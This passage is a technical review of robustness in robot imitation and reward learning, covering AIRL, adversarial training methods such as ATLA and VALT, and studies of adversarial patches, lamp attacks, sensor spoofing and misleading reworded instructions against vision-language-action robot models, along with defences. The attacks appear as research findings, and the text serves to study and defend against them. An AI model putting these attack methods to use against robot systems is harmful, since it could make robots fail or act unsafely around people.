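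Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed AIRL, a first stage that produces a reward other policies can reuse. They point out that GAIL's discriminator can't provide such a reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can't tell them apart and outputs 0.5 for every state and action. A second policy trained on this output would get the same reward for every action.

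AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed structure:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f / [exp f + π(a | s)], with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Training alternates as in GAIL, with the policy learning from the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). The function h absorbs the expected future reward, so the second stage can discard h and use g as the learned reward. The learned reward g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics satisfy a technical condition.

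Even that constant can matter in tasks that end early. If a crash ends the episode, a positive constant at every step rewards the robot for prolonging the run, while a negative one can make crashing score higher than continuing.

In small, randomly generated tasks with 16 states, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward exactly. In larger simulations, policies retrained on AIRL's reward still did well after significant changes in the dynamics, while GAIL failed. The sensors worked in all these tests.

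### Different rewards that fit the same recordings

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour when the sensors work, and some of the differences between them are harmless. For any function Φ of the state, the reward

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policy as r. Over a long run the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the agent's actions. A sensory attack changes the actions but not how the world responds to them, so the terms still cancel and the second stage still finds the right policy.

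Fu and colleagues explain that a change in the dynamics can break this. If the learned reward takes only the state and action as input, its Φ terms are based on the next state each action led to under the old dynamics. Under new dynamics, the terms no longer cancel.

The ambiguity at the junction with two look-alike states is more serious. The recordings show only that the expert preferred a correct turn to stopping or turning the wrong way. Let a correct turn be worth 1, stopping v and a wrong turn w. Under attack, stopping guarantees v, and a coin flip between the turns guarantees an average of (1 + w)/2. No policy can guarantee more than the larger of the two, so stopping is best if v is closer to 1 than to w.

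The junction's original values (v = 0.3 and w = −10) meet this condition, but v = −20 doesn't. The second stage can therefore produce either policy, depending on which of these rewards the first stage happens to return.

An expert who sometimes made mistakes would reveal more. AIRL assumes that the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Under this assumption, stopping is the better response to an attack if

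p_stop² > p_correct · p_wrong

where each p is how often the expert takes that action at the junction. This test needs an enormous amount of data. Suppose the expert stopped on 100 of 10,000 visits. Stopping is then justified only if the true rate of wrong turns is below about one in 10,000, and 10,000 visits without a wrong turn can't establish that. Human mistakes may not follow the formula either.

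In theory, AIRL's f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. If the expert never stopped and never turned the wrong way, f is therefore minus infinity for both actions, and the learned values depend on when training ended and how the network generalises.

Someone who knows the task could settle the matter by saying whether stopping is less than half as bad as a wrong turn.

### False observations in the reward model

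The input to a learned reward can also be wrong. Suppose the lane-keeping car's reward is −x², which is highest in the centre of the lane, and its sensor always reads 0.1 metres too high. If only the policy receives this reading, the car learns to steer until the sensor shows 0.1, which puts it in the centre. If the reward model receives the reading too, the reward is highest at x = −0.1, so the car learns to drive 10 centimetres off centre and still gets perfect training scores.

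In a simulator, designers can avoid this by giving the reward model the true state or an undisturbed image. A physical robot that practises with a camera-based reward may have no undisturbed image, in which case its reward model needs a separate camera or other sensor that the attacker can't reach.

Nakanishi and colleagues note that researchers typically treat attacks on the reward as a training problem, because the policy no longer uses the reward once training ends. But some robots might keep learning after deployment, or use a reward model to compare possible actions or decide whether a task is finished. A false observation can then change the robot's behaviour through the reward model, even if the policy would have ignored it.

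A reward model can also omit something that the expert took for granted. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study agents that maximise a reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. They call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy exceeds the cost limit, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one. An attacker with a large enough budget can therefore make the agent unsafe by choosing false observations that raise its reward.

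Suppose a reward model captures a driver's wish to make quick progress but not the speed limit. The second stage then trains the car against an adversary that lowers this reward, for example by slowing the car, so the car gets no practice against an adversary that makes it speed. Liu and colleagues train agents against attackers that maximise either the cost or the reward, and report that the agents become better at respecting the safety limit under attack. To use the cost-maximising attacker after reward learning, somebody would have to specify the cost or infer it from the recordings as well.

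### Smoothing the reward model

Adding a discriminator to imitation doesn't by itself make a policy robust. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* compares plain cloning with a GAIL-style model that has the same policy network. Both had errors below 0.08 on undisturbed inputs. Across all the models tested, a one-step attack raised the average position error by 1.0 to 1.5 metres and the error at the end of the predicted path by 1.8 to 2.9 metres. The GAIL-style model's average error rose slightly less at only some intersections. Its training added a discriminator to the usual cloning loss and included no disturbed inputs, so the comparison doesn't test the two-stage approach.

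The attack was also stronger than its budget of 0.05 suggests, because that limit applied to each input in its own unit. A position could shift by only 5 centimetres, but if lane curvature was measured in inverse metres, the same limit allowed the attack to make a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

Memarian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness for Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, try to reduce this sensitivity by smoothing GAIL's discriminator. Near each state, they search for the altered observation ŝ that changes the discriminator's output most. In outline, they then add the penalty

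λ · E max |D(ŝ, a) − D(s, a)|, with the maximum over ŝ in B(s)

to the discriminator's loss. This resembles SR2L, which penalises the same kind of change in a cloned policy's action. They also use a smoothness penalty on the policy itself.

Their main claim is that a smooth discriminator leads to a smooth policy. The supporting theorem links a smooth reward to a smooth value function, provided that γC < 1, where C can be understood as the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby runs grows in one step.

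A short calculation explains the condition. Suppose two runs start a distance d apart, and the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance. After t steps the runs are at most Cᵗd apart, so their rewards differ by at most L_r·Cᵗd. Adding up the discounted differences gives

|V(s) − V(ŝ)| ≤ L_r·d·[1 + γC + (γC)² + …] = L_r·d/(1 − γC)

The sum is finite only if γC < 1, so with γ = 0.99, C must be below about 1.01. The lane-keeping car meets this condition because two cars that receive the same commands stay the same distance apart. A one-metre pole balanced on its end does not meet it, because at 50 steps per second a small uncorrected tilt grows by about 8 percent per step. The condition may also fail for walking robots, which tend to fall over.

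A smooth value function doesn't guarantee a smooth policy. Where two routes round an obstacle are equally good, the best action may switch from left to right while the value hardly changes. A policy that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q) avoids this sudden switch, but the resulting guarantee of smoothness can be weak. With L_r = 1, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, an alteration of 0.03 could still change an action's probability by a factor of about 400.

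Smoothing the reward could do harm at the junction, because a very smooth reward model can't give the same turn such different values in two nearly identical states. If the penalty pulls the two values together, the second stage will underestimate the danger of a wrong turn.

Memarian and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking and running robots (Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah) with Gaussian noise added to the observations. They report that their policies did significantly better than those of leading GAIL-type methods, but they published the comparisons as plots without exact figures. In an appendix, where they measured distance by the largest change in any single reading, they found no gain in one case.

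Noise is a much weaker test than an adaptive adversary. Zhang and colleagues attacked a reward-trained agent on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The agent scored 5687 without a disturbance, 5261 under random noise and −872 under their learned adversary with the same budget. The noise tests therefore don't show whether a smoother discriminator protects a policy against an attacker.

### Training against an adversary

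Zhang and colleagues also proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which could serve as the second stage. The adversary first learns to lower the return of a fixed agent. The agent then learns to raise its return against the fixed adversary, and the two steps repeat. ATLA can correct weaknesses in the agent's plan that a smoother network would leave in place.

An agent trained on a learned reward can also learn to use memory. In the small grid where an adversary repeatedly led an optimal agent into a trap, a controller with eight internal states almost eliminated the effect of the attack. An expert who sees the true cell doesn't need this memory, so an agent would hardly learn to use it from clean recordings. On all four simulated robots, ATLA agents with memory earned more reward under the strongest attack than ATLA agents without it. Memory alone wasn't enough, since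 an agent with memory but no adversarial training still earned −886 on HalfCheetah.

Training against a learned adversary (ATLA) worked best in combination with a smoothness penalty. Under the strongest attack on Ant, agents earned a reward of 716 with ATLA and memory, 2511 with the penalty alone and 3765 with all three. On HalfCheetah, the corresponding rewards were 2485, 3028 and 4806.

ATLA takes about twice as many practice steps as ordinary training, because the adversary needs runs of its own. Nakanishi and colleagues' method, VALT, avoids these extra runs. The adversary loses whatever the agent gains, so the agent's own value estimates also indicate which false observation would do the most harm. If the true state is s and the agent receives ŝ, its expected return is

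V(s, ŝ) = E[Q(s, a)], with a drawn from π(· | ŝ)

plus a small bonus for random behaviour. VALT-SOFT draws each permitted ŝ with a probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/β). Harmful observations are therefore common, but milder ones still occur. As β gets smaller, the adversary comes closer to the worst case. VALT-EPS mixes the single worst observation it can find with random ones.

The table gives average rewards without an attack, then the lowest average under any of eight disturbances. The ordinary agent, the agent trained with the smoothness penalty and both VALT versions use soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that reuses old experience. Some ATLA and VALT agents also use the smoothness penalty.

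| Robot | Ordinary agent | Smoothness penalty | ATLA | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10985 / −51 | 6350 / 2026 | 5082 / 3504 | 6027 / 4647 | 5881 / 3584 |
| Hopper | 3199 / 2979 | 3237 / 2947 | 3484 / 1806 | 3297 / 3212 | 3228 / 2986 |
| Walker2d | 5866 / 337 | 5840 / 5180 | 3948 / 2359 | 5901 / 3442 | 5604 / 4981 |
| Ant | 6583 / −1953 | 6790 / 68 | 5433 / 2408 | 6332 / 1487 | 6719 / 2757 |

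VALT needed between 0.5 and 3 million practice steps, compared with 10 to 20 million for ATLA. Its robustness varied by robot. On HalfCheetah, both versions of VALT earned just over half the ordinary agent's clean reward. On Walker2d, the simpler smoothness penalty did best, and on Hopper the ordinary agent was already about as robust as VALT-SOFT. VALT-SOFT's result on Ant has a standard deviation of about 1300, so its lead over ATLA is uncertain. ATLA's own score on Ant was 3765 in the original paper and 2408 here, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the attacks and training runs.

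The second stage also needs to train on some clean observations. On Ant, using only attacked observations made VALT-SOFT too pessimistic, and training failed. An equal mix of attacked and clean observations generally worked well.

All of these agents learned from the true reward. No published study seems to have trained a policy against a learned sensor adversary using a reward inferred from demonstrations. The nearest test is in *RILe (2024)*, which compares a new reward-learning method with AIRL. Both methods learned a reward in an undisturbed environment, and new agents then trained on that fixed reward with random noise added to their actions. RILe's reward was more robust to this noise. Action noise takes agents into new true states, so the test shows how well a reward works in those states, but the agents' sensors remained accurate.

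Recent robustness research appears to focus on policies, with little work on reward models that robots learn from demonstrations or video. For example, *RobustVLA (2025)* uses reinforcement learning to make large robot models more resistant to disturbed images and actions.

If the two stages were combined, an adversary that minimises the learned reward would also exploit the reward model's mistakes. It would push the agent towards safe states that the model rates too low, and the agent would waste effort learning to avoid them. It would have no reason to send the agent to dangerous states that the model rates too high, so the agent would get no practice at staying away from those. Such errors are most likely far from the recorded states, and attacked runs can end up there. The final test therefore needs a measure of success other than the learned reward, such as crashes or completed tasks.

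### When the learner's view of the expert is noisy

In the reverse problem, the expert sees clearly but the learner's observations of the expert are noisy. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, study a robot that must slip past a patrolling robot. From its hiding place, the intruder mostly hears the patroller and rarely sees it. Because sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, it indicates how far away the patroller is, and changes in intensity indicate whether the patroller is approaching or leaving.

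The method treats the patroller's path as hidden and repeats two steps. It first estimates the probability of each path T given the sounds ω:

P(T | ω) ∝ P(ω | T) · P(T)

The first factor comes from a model of the sound, and the second comes from the patroller's possible movements and the current estimate of its reward. The method then adjusts this estimate until the predicted behaviour matches the average over the probable paths. The reward estimate thus helps to correct for a misleading sound.

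A simpler method picks the most likely position and action at each moment and learns from the resulting path. In simulation, the full method outperformed it as noise increased. The researchers also ran ten physical trials per method, in which the intruder had 30 minutes to learn the patrol and reach its goal unseen. The intruder succeeded seven times with the full method, four times with the simpler one and once when it set off at a random time. If the full and simpler methods were equally likely to succeed, the full method would lead by at least this much almost one time in five.

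This technique repairs noisy recordings, so it adds nothing when the demonstrations are already clean. It also needs a fixed, known model of the noise, which an adversary doesn't have to follow. A patroller that knew about the microphone could play recorded motor sounds from another part of the corridor.

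## Large robot models trained on human demonstrations

Vision-language-action models apply behavioural cloning on a much larger scale than the soda-can experiment. They start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the internet, and may then train on about a million robot demonstrations. This breadth helps them follow new instructions and handle new objects, but it hasn't made them safe from disturbed cameras. In simulated tests, a patch covering 5 percent of the image cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a widely tested model, from 75 percent to zero.

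### From internet images to robot actions

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern models of this kind share. An image encoder divides the camera picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A language model receives these embeddings and the written instruction. An action decoder turns the language model's output into robot commands.

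OpenVLA divides each component of a movement into bins and predicts the right bin as if it were the next word of a text. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, uses flow matching, which moves a set of random numbers z step by step towards a sequence of actions. Its training takes a recorded action sequence a, picks a random point τ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the network v to minimise

E ‖v(τa + (1 − τ)z, o) − (a − z)‖²

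where o stands for the images and the instruction. The network thus learns the direction that leads from random numbers to what the expert did.

The encoder and the language model first learn from pictures and text. The robot model then learns from demonstrations by behavioural cloning, which constrains its actions on unfamiliar images no more than it does for small policies. Open X-Embodiment, a major source of demonstrations, combines about a million recordings of 22 types of robot from 21 institutions. Users usually fine-tune the trained model on a smaller set of demonstrations for their own robot and tasks.

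Such a collection covers many cameras, rooms and lighting conditions, so it can teach a model that the same action fits scenes that look different. But each image shows the scene the robot was actually in, and the collection includes no images that an attacker has designed to mislead the model.

### Patches in simulated camera images

A patch attack replaces one small region of the image. Pixels inside the region can take any value, so the attacker is limited by the region's size rather than by a small ε for every pixel. The set B(s) contains every image that matches the true one outside the region. People can easily see the patch, but an attacker could print it and place it in view of the camera without breaking into the robot's software.

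*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in 2024 before its publication, was the first systematic study of adversarial patches against these models. One of its patches pushes OpenVLA's predicted action as far as possible from the correct one, and another changes the direction in which the gripper moves. An attacker needs all the model's weights to compute either patch. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), another early study, found that patches did more damage when the attacker knew more about the model.

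Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed an attack that needs only the encoders' weights. Their embedding-disruption patch changes both the image embeddings and how well they match the words of the instruction as much as possible. They tested it on the four LIBERO suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), each with ten tasks, using 50 runs per task and three random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the suites.

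| Model | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75 | 53 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 86 | 35 |
| π0 | 85 | 81 | 54 |

A meaningless patch of the same size lowers OpenVLA's success rate by 21 points, so part of the damage comes from something unfamiliar in view or from hiding part of the scene, and the rest comes from the adversarial pattern. *VLAGuard* (2026) reports similar figures for OpenVLA, with success at 77 percent without a patch, about 50 percent with a random one and zero with the embedding-disruption patch. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the two 2024 patches were almost as damaging and left OpenVLA with 3 percent success.

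π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of OpenVLA, also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues added a separate patch to each camera's image because they couldn't work out in real time how a single patch would look from both cameras. A printed patch in the room would move across the wrist camera's view as the arm moved. The results for these two models therefore better represent an attacker who can edit the camera images than one who can only leave a printed sheet on the table.

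All the patches contained shapes that resemble a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders have overfitted to the appearance of arms, because most of the training images come from an external camera that always has the arm in view. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) later reported a result that fits this explanation. With a second robot arm added to the camera image, success across the four suites was only 1 to 7 percent for OpenVLA and 25 to 61 percent for π0.

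The same paper computed patches on the Spatial suite alone and tested them on all four suites. With one of these patches, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 7 percent of runs in any suite, and π0 succeeded in 8 to 40 percent, depending on the suite. The paper's proposed defence compares the camera image with the robot's own joint readings. This should expose a false image of the arm, but not a false image of the target object, which wouldn't contradict those readings.

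### Attacks from the first frames or through the instruction

An attacker near a robot may see only the beginning of a task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) designed each patch from the first 10 to 40 frames and then left it unchanged. The attacker still needed information from inside the model, including which parts of the image the model associates with the words of the instruction. Patches designed from 30 frames made OpenVLA fail in 81 percent of LIBERO runs on average, and those designed from 10 frames in 59 percent. Compressing or blurring the images before they reached the model barely lowered the 81 percent failure rate, to 79 and 80 percent respectively.

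These rates count every failed run, including runs that would have failed without a patch. The paper also reports only a 12 percent failure rate on Long with one of the 2024 patches when the attacker designed it from ten frames. But in the tests by Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA failed almost half the Long tasks with no patch. The two studies must have used different models or counted failures differently, so subtracting one study's baseline from the other's result wouldn't show how much damage the patch did.

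In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) altered the instruction as well as the image. For example, they replaced "the black bowl" with "the one", and OpenVLA then picked up the wrong object. Four types of guided rewording caused failure in 40 to 74 percent of runs on average. Changing the image and the wording together so that they no longer matched raised the average failure rates to between 96 and 100 percent. A patch on the robot's arm caused failure every time.

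Random noise was also harmful, with average failure rates ranging from 48 percent for ordinary Gaussian noise to 85 percent for scattered black and white pixels. Only the largest differences are informative, because the experiment had only five trials per task and the paper gives no success rate for the undisturbed model. The failure rate for one kind of noise also differs between the paper's text and its table (83 and 54 percent).

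### Tests with real cameras, lamps and microphones

A pattern that works as a software overlay may fail when printed. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey in which 29 of the 58 attack records include sensor attacks, lists the conditions a physical attack has to work under: changes in viewing angle, distance and lighting; objects blocking the view; robot movement; and automatic exposure adjustment by the camera.

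The group that designed patches from the first frames also printed one, 18 centimetres square, and placed it in the workspace of a real arm. OpenVLA controlled the arm using an overhead camera. Over 50 trials per condition, success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72 to 12 percent, and success at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58 to 8 percent. Both drops are much too large to be due to chance. However, the patch faced the camera throughout, which avoided most changes in viewing angle, and the group did not test a plain or randomly printed sheet for comparison. Such a sheet considerably harmed performance in the simulated tests, so the printed pattern may not explain the whole drop.

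In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe and colleagues attacked robot models with a lamp. Their attacker doesn't know the model's weights or training data and sets the lamp's colour, brightness, height and beam width once. Like a sticker on a road sign, the lamp changes what the camera sees without moving any objects. The researchers searched for damaging settings in a simulator, then chose the most effective one on a real arm. In 40 trials per condition, success at putting a red ball into a bin fell from 67.5 percent to zero for SmolVLA and from 77.5 to 25 percent for π0.5. These failures occurred even with the cameras' standard corrections, automatic exposure and white balance, turned on.

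An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, which matter if a robot receives its instructions by voice. They first simulated the physical effect of each attack to test many models and tasks, then confirmed the attacks on real robots. They found significant vulnerabilities that depended on the task and the model's design. Training on simulated attacks made the models more robust.

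### Ordinary changes can do similar damage

In Watanabe and colleagues' simulations, SmolVLA succeeded in 76 percent of runs under normal light, averaged over the Spatial, Object and Long suites. It succeeded in 15 percent with random lamp settings and in none with the setting optimised to make it fail. Most of the drop in success therefore required no search for a harmful setting. The researchers conclude that the basic weakness is poor generalisation, and that it needs fixing before studies of sophisticated attacks can be very informative.

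*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models under changes in camera position, robot starting position, lighting, background, noise, object layout and instruction wording. Success fell most sharply when the camera or the robot's starting position changed. These two changes leave the sensors intact and expose a gap in the recorded demonstrations that would exist without any attacker, even though the models had learned from many cameras before fine-tuning.

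In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues compared 17 disturbances of images, actions, instructions and surroundings, and trained π0 to withstand them. Their method, RobustVLA, learns from recorded demonstrations and is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of the same name. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO for the image and lighting disturbances. In the "random choice" version, each training step uses a disturbance picked at random.

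| Disturbance | π0 | Random choice | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 88.7 | 95.5 |
| Altered colours | 61.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 72.3 | 92.7 |
| Changed lighting | 94.3 | 89.0 | 95.6 |

π0 hardly noticed the change in lighting, whereas SmolVLA failed most of the time under random lamps. The two studies used different models and different kinds of light, so neither result shows how robust these models are to lighting in general.

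Errors in the robot's actions did more harm than most image disturbances. Action noise of 2.5 percent of the maximum reduced π0's success rate to 52.4 percent, and noise of 5 percent reduced it to zero. The researchers conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system. However, the comparison depends partly on how the noise is scaled, because a given percentage of the possible range doesn't mean the same thing for a motor command as for a pixel. The result still matters for adversarial sensing, because false images do harm by changing the robot's actions.

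### Whether scale and pretraining help

None of these studies varies the amount of pretraining while holding everything else constant, so the effect of scale can only be inferred from indirect comparisons. Across Guo and colleagues' disturbances, π0 did 27.9 points better than OpenVLA but only 5.1 points better than π0-FAST, which uses the same image-language network but predicts actions as tokens. How a model produces actions therefore seems to explain a small part of π0's lead over OpenVLA. Xu and colleagues suggest that π0 resists patches better because its pretraining included wrist cameras. OpenVLA-OFT received wrist images only during fine-tuning, after its encoder had already learned mainly from outside views. If they are right, the variety of camera views matters more than the number of recordings.

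More demonstrations of the task itself can also help. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations of one task with a real arm. The three versions succeeded in 37.5, 60 and 65 percent of trials with disturbances, and in every trial without them. With 40 trials each, the last two rates differ by only two successes, so it's unclear whether π0 had stopped improving. RobustVLA reached 92.5 percent with 25 demonstrations.

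Pretraining also gives attackers a new opening. Developers often take a public image encoder and change it little or not at all during robot training. In their survey of robots and other embodied systems, Li, Zheng and colleagues warn that the weaknesses of such an encoder spread to every system built on it. An attacker may therefore be able to study part of a secret robot model by downloading its encoder. If the developer has retrained the encoder, an adversarial patch designed on the public version may not work on the robot.

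OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA all have public weights, so researchers outside the development teams could test them. These tests don't show how robot models with private weights behave. A developer's robustness figures would be comparable only if they gave success rates on the same tasks with no disturbance, with a random disturbance, and under an attack designed for that model. A model that does well on "noisy images" could still fail completely when its camera sees a patch computed to attack it.

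### Retraining only the image encoder

Xu and colleagues propose a defence that retrains only OpenVLA's image encoder and leaves the language model and action decoder unchanged. The retraining uses recorded camera images and instructions, but not the expert's actions.

Training starts with two copies of the encoder. One copy, E₀, stays fixed as a reference, while the other, E, learns. The training program also creates a patch of random pixels. At each step it takes a batch of recorded images v and changes the patch slightly to disrupt the embeddings more. It then pastes the patch into the images, which gives v′, and adjusts E to reduce

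½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps the embeddings of undisturbed images close to the original ones, so the language model can still use them. The second term makes a patched image produce the embedding of the same image without the patch. After every 1,000 steps the patch starts again from random pixels, so the encoder doesn't learn to resist only one pattern. The encoder also trains on the unfinished patches, not just the strongest one.

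The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The encoder trained only on patches of the embedding-disruption type.

| Test | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 75 | 73 |
| Random patch | 53 | 73 |
| Embedding-disruption patch | 0 | 34 |
| 2024 patch, action error | 3 | 22 |
| 2024 patch, movement direction | 3 | 39 |

Random patches became almost harmless, and the encoder gained some resistance to both patches from 2024, which it hadn't trained on. But even against the type of patch the encoder had trained on, OpenVLA succeeded on average only about half as often as without a patch. Results also varied widely between suites, with 61 percent success on Spatial but only 9 percent on Long under the embedding-disruption patch. Compounding error, which *STRONG-VLA* (2026) describes as a particular problem in long tasks,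 may explain part of this gap.

This method resembles the SR2L smoothness penalty, which also encourages the same output on clean and altered inputs. Here the fixed reference prevents the encoder from achieving this by giving every image the same embedding, but it also carries over any mistakes that the original encoder made. If the patch covers the object that the robot needs, the encoder is trained to represent an object that isn't visible, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge could harm its performance.

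### Training against many disturbances

RobustVLA changes more of the model and keeps the expert's action as the target. For each training example, it disturbs the images or the instruction and trains π0 to produce the recorded action anyway. It also changes the pixels by up to 8/255 of their range, using the most harmful change it can find. A separate loss term shifts the recorded actions in the direction that the model fits worst, to prepare it for errors in its own movements.

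Deciding which disturbance to practise is a problem in itself. Let r be the recent increase in training loss caused by a disturbance, m the number of times the method has used that disturbance, and n the number of training steps so far. At each step, the method picks the disturbance with the highest value of

r + α√(log n / m)

The first term favours disturbances that still do harm, and the second favours those the method has rarely tried. The constant α sets the balance between them. In a pilot study, success rates were lower when the loss was higher, which gives some support for using the loss as a measure of harm.

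RobustVLA raised average success across all 17 disturbances from 62.6 to 76.6 percent. Training on randomly chosen disturbances gave 61.8 percent, slightly worse than no extra training. This random training helped π0 with noise and dead pixels but made it worse at handling irrelevant objects and confusing instructions. So adding variety to the training images doesn't guarantee a more robust model, even if each disturbance looks realistic.

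Most of the image disturbances in RobustVLA's test also appeared in its training. When the test applied outside forces to the arm, which training had not included, success rose only from 37.1 to 40.8 percent. The test also included no patch or pixel pattern computed to attack the trained model, so it can't show whether RobustVLA would withstand one.

### Robust to light but blind to colour

Of the image disturbances in the table, altered colours remained the hardest for RobustVLA. They differ from noise and dead pixels because the task may depend on colour. To prepare their SmolVLA model for coloured lamps, Watanabe and colleagues randomly changed the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of its training images, which taught it to ignore colour. The hue could shift by up to 180 degrees, which turns red into cyan.

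In simulation, the retrained model succeeded in 93.2 percent of runs on the Object suite under the lamp setting that had reduced the original model to zero. However, it had stopped using colour. Converting its camera images to grey barely changed its success rate, which was 89.8 percent in colour and 90.5 percent in grey, while the original model fell from 89.4 to 10 percent. The benchmark scores didn't reveal this problem because the tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart objects of the same shape by colour alone.

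The researchers then gave a real arm a red ball and a blue ball and told it which one to pick up. They compared the original training, training with random colour changes, and ChromaGuard, a version of the random changes that leaves hue unchanged and varies only the other properties. The table gives success rates in percent under normal light and under the lamp attack, with 40 trials per condition for the single red ball and 80 for the choice between two balls.

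| Model and training | One red ball | Red or blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, original | 67.5 / 0 | 78.8 / 21.3 |
| SmolVLA, all colour changes | 77.5 / 67.5 | 48.8 / 37.5 |
| SmolVLA, hue unchanged | 85.0 / 67.5 | 95.0 / 88.8 |
| π0.5, original | 77.5 / 25.0 | 47.5 / 18.8 |
| π0.5, all colour changes | 77.5 / 77.5 | 40.0 / 47.5 |
| π0.5, hue unchanged | 80.0 / 77.5 | 51.3 / 55.0 |

Under normal light, SmolVLA with all colour changes picked the correct ball in 39 of 80 trials. In 37 of its 41 failures it picked a ball of the wrong colour, so it was choosing almost at random. The original model picked the wrong colour only twice.

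The averaging result for experts who see more than the learner helps to explain this. With random hue shifts, a ball that looks red in a training image may actually be blue, so its apparent colour alone doesn't show which ball the instruction means. A learner that relies on that colour can do no better than reproduce the average of the expert's choices, which is a coin flip. It could instead compare the ball with the rest of the scene, since a hue shift changes all the colours together, but SmolVLA evidently didn't learn to do this.

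π0.5 is a poor test of this effect. Its original version picked the correct ball 38 times and the wrong colour 35 times, so it already made little use of colour. The fall from 47.5 to 40 percent after retraining is well within the margin of error. Keeping the hue unchanged didn't teach π0.5 to choose the right ball either. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in its pretraining, which would be a case where scale failed to supply information that the task needs.

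Training SmolVLA on image changes that kept the hue fixed made it robust and left it able to distinguish colours. On a harder task with red and pink objects, it reached 82.5 percent under normal light and 72.5 percent under attack, while the version trained on all colour changes reached 50 percent under normal light. The researchers call the method adversarial training, although it picks image changes at random instead of searching for the worst ones. They leave lamps that change during a task and attackers who adapt to the robot's behaviour for future work.

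Apparent robustness to changes in language may be misleading in the same way. In *LIBERO-Plus*, changes in wording caused the second-smallest average loss, 25.3 points, but further tests suggested that the models were relying less on the instruction than expected and more on visual cues. A model that ignores part of its input can't be misled by changes to that part. A robustness test therefore needs tasks that the model can't complete without the disturbed information, such as choosing between two balls that differ only in colour or following two different instructions in the same scene.
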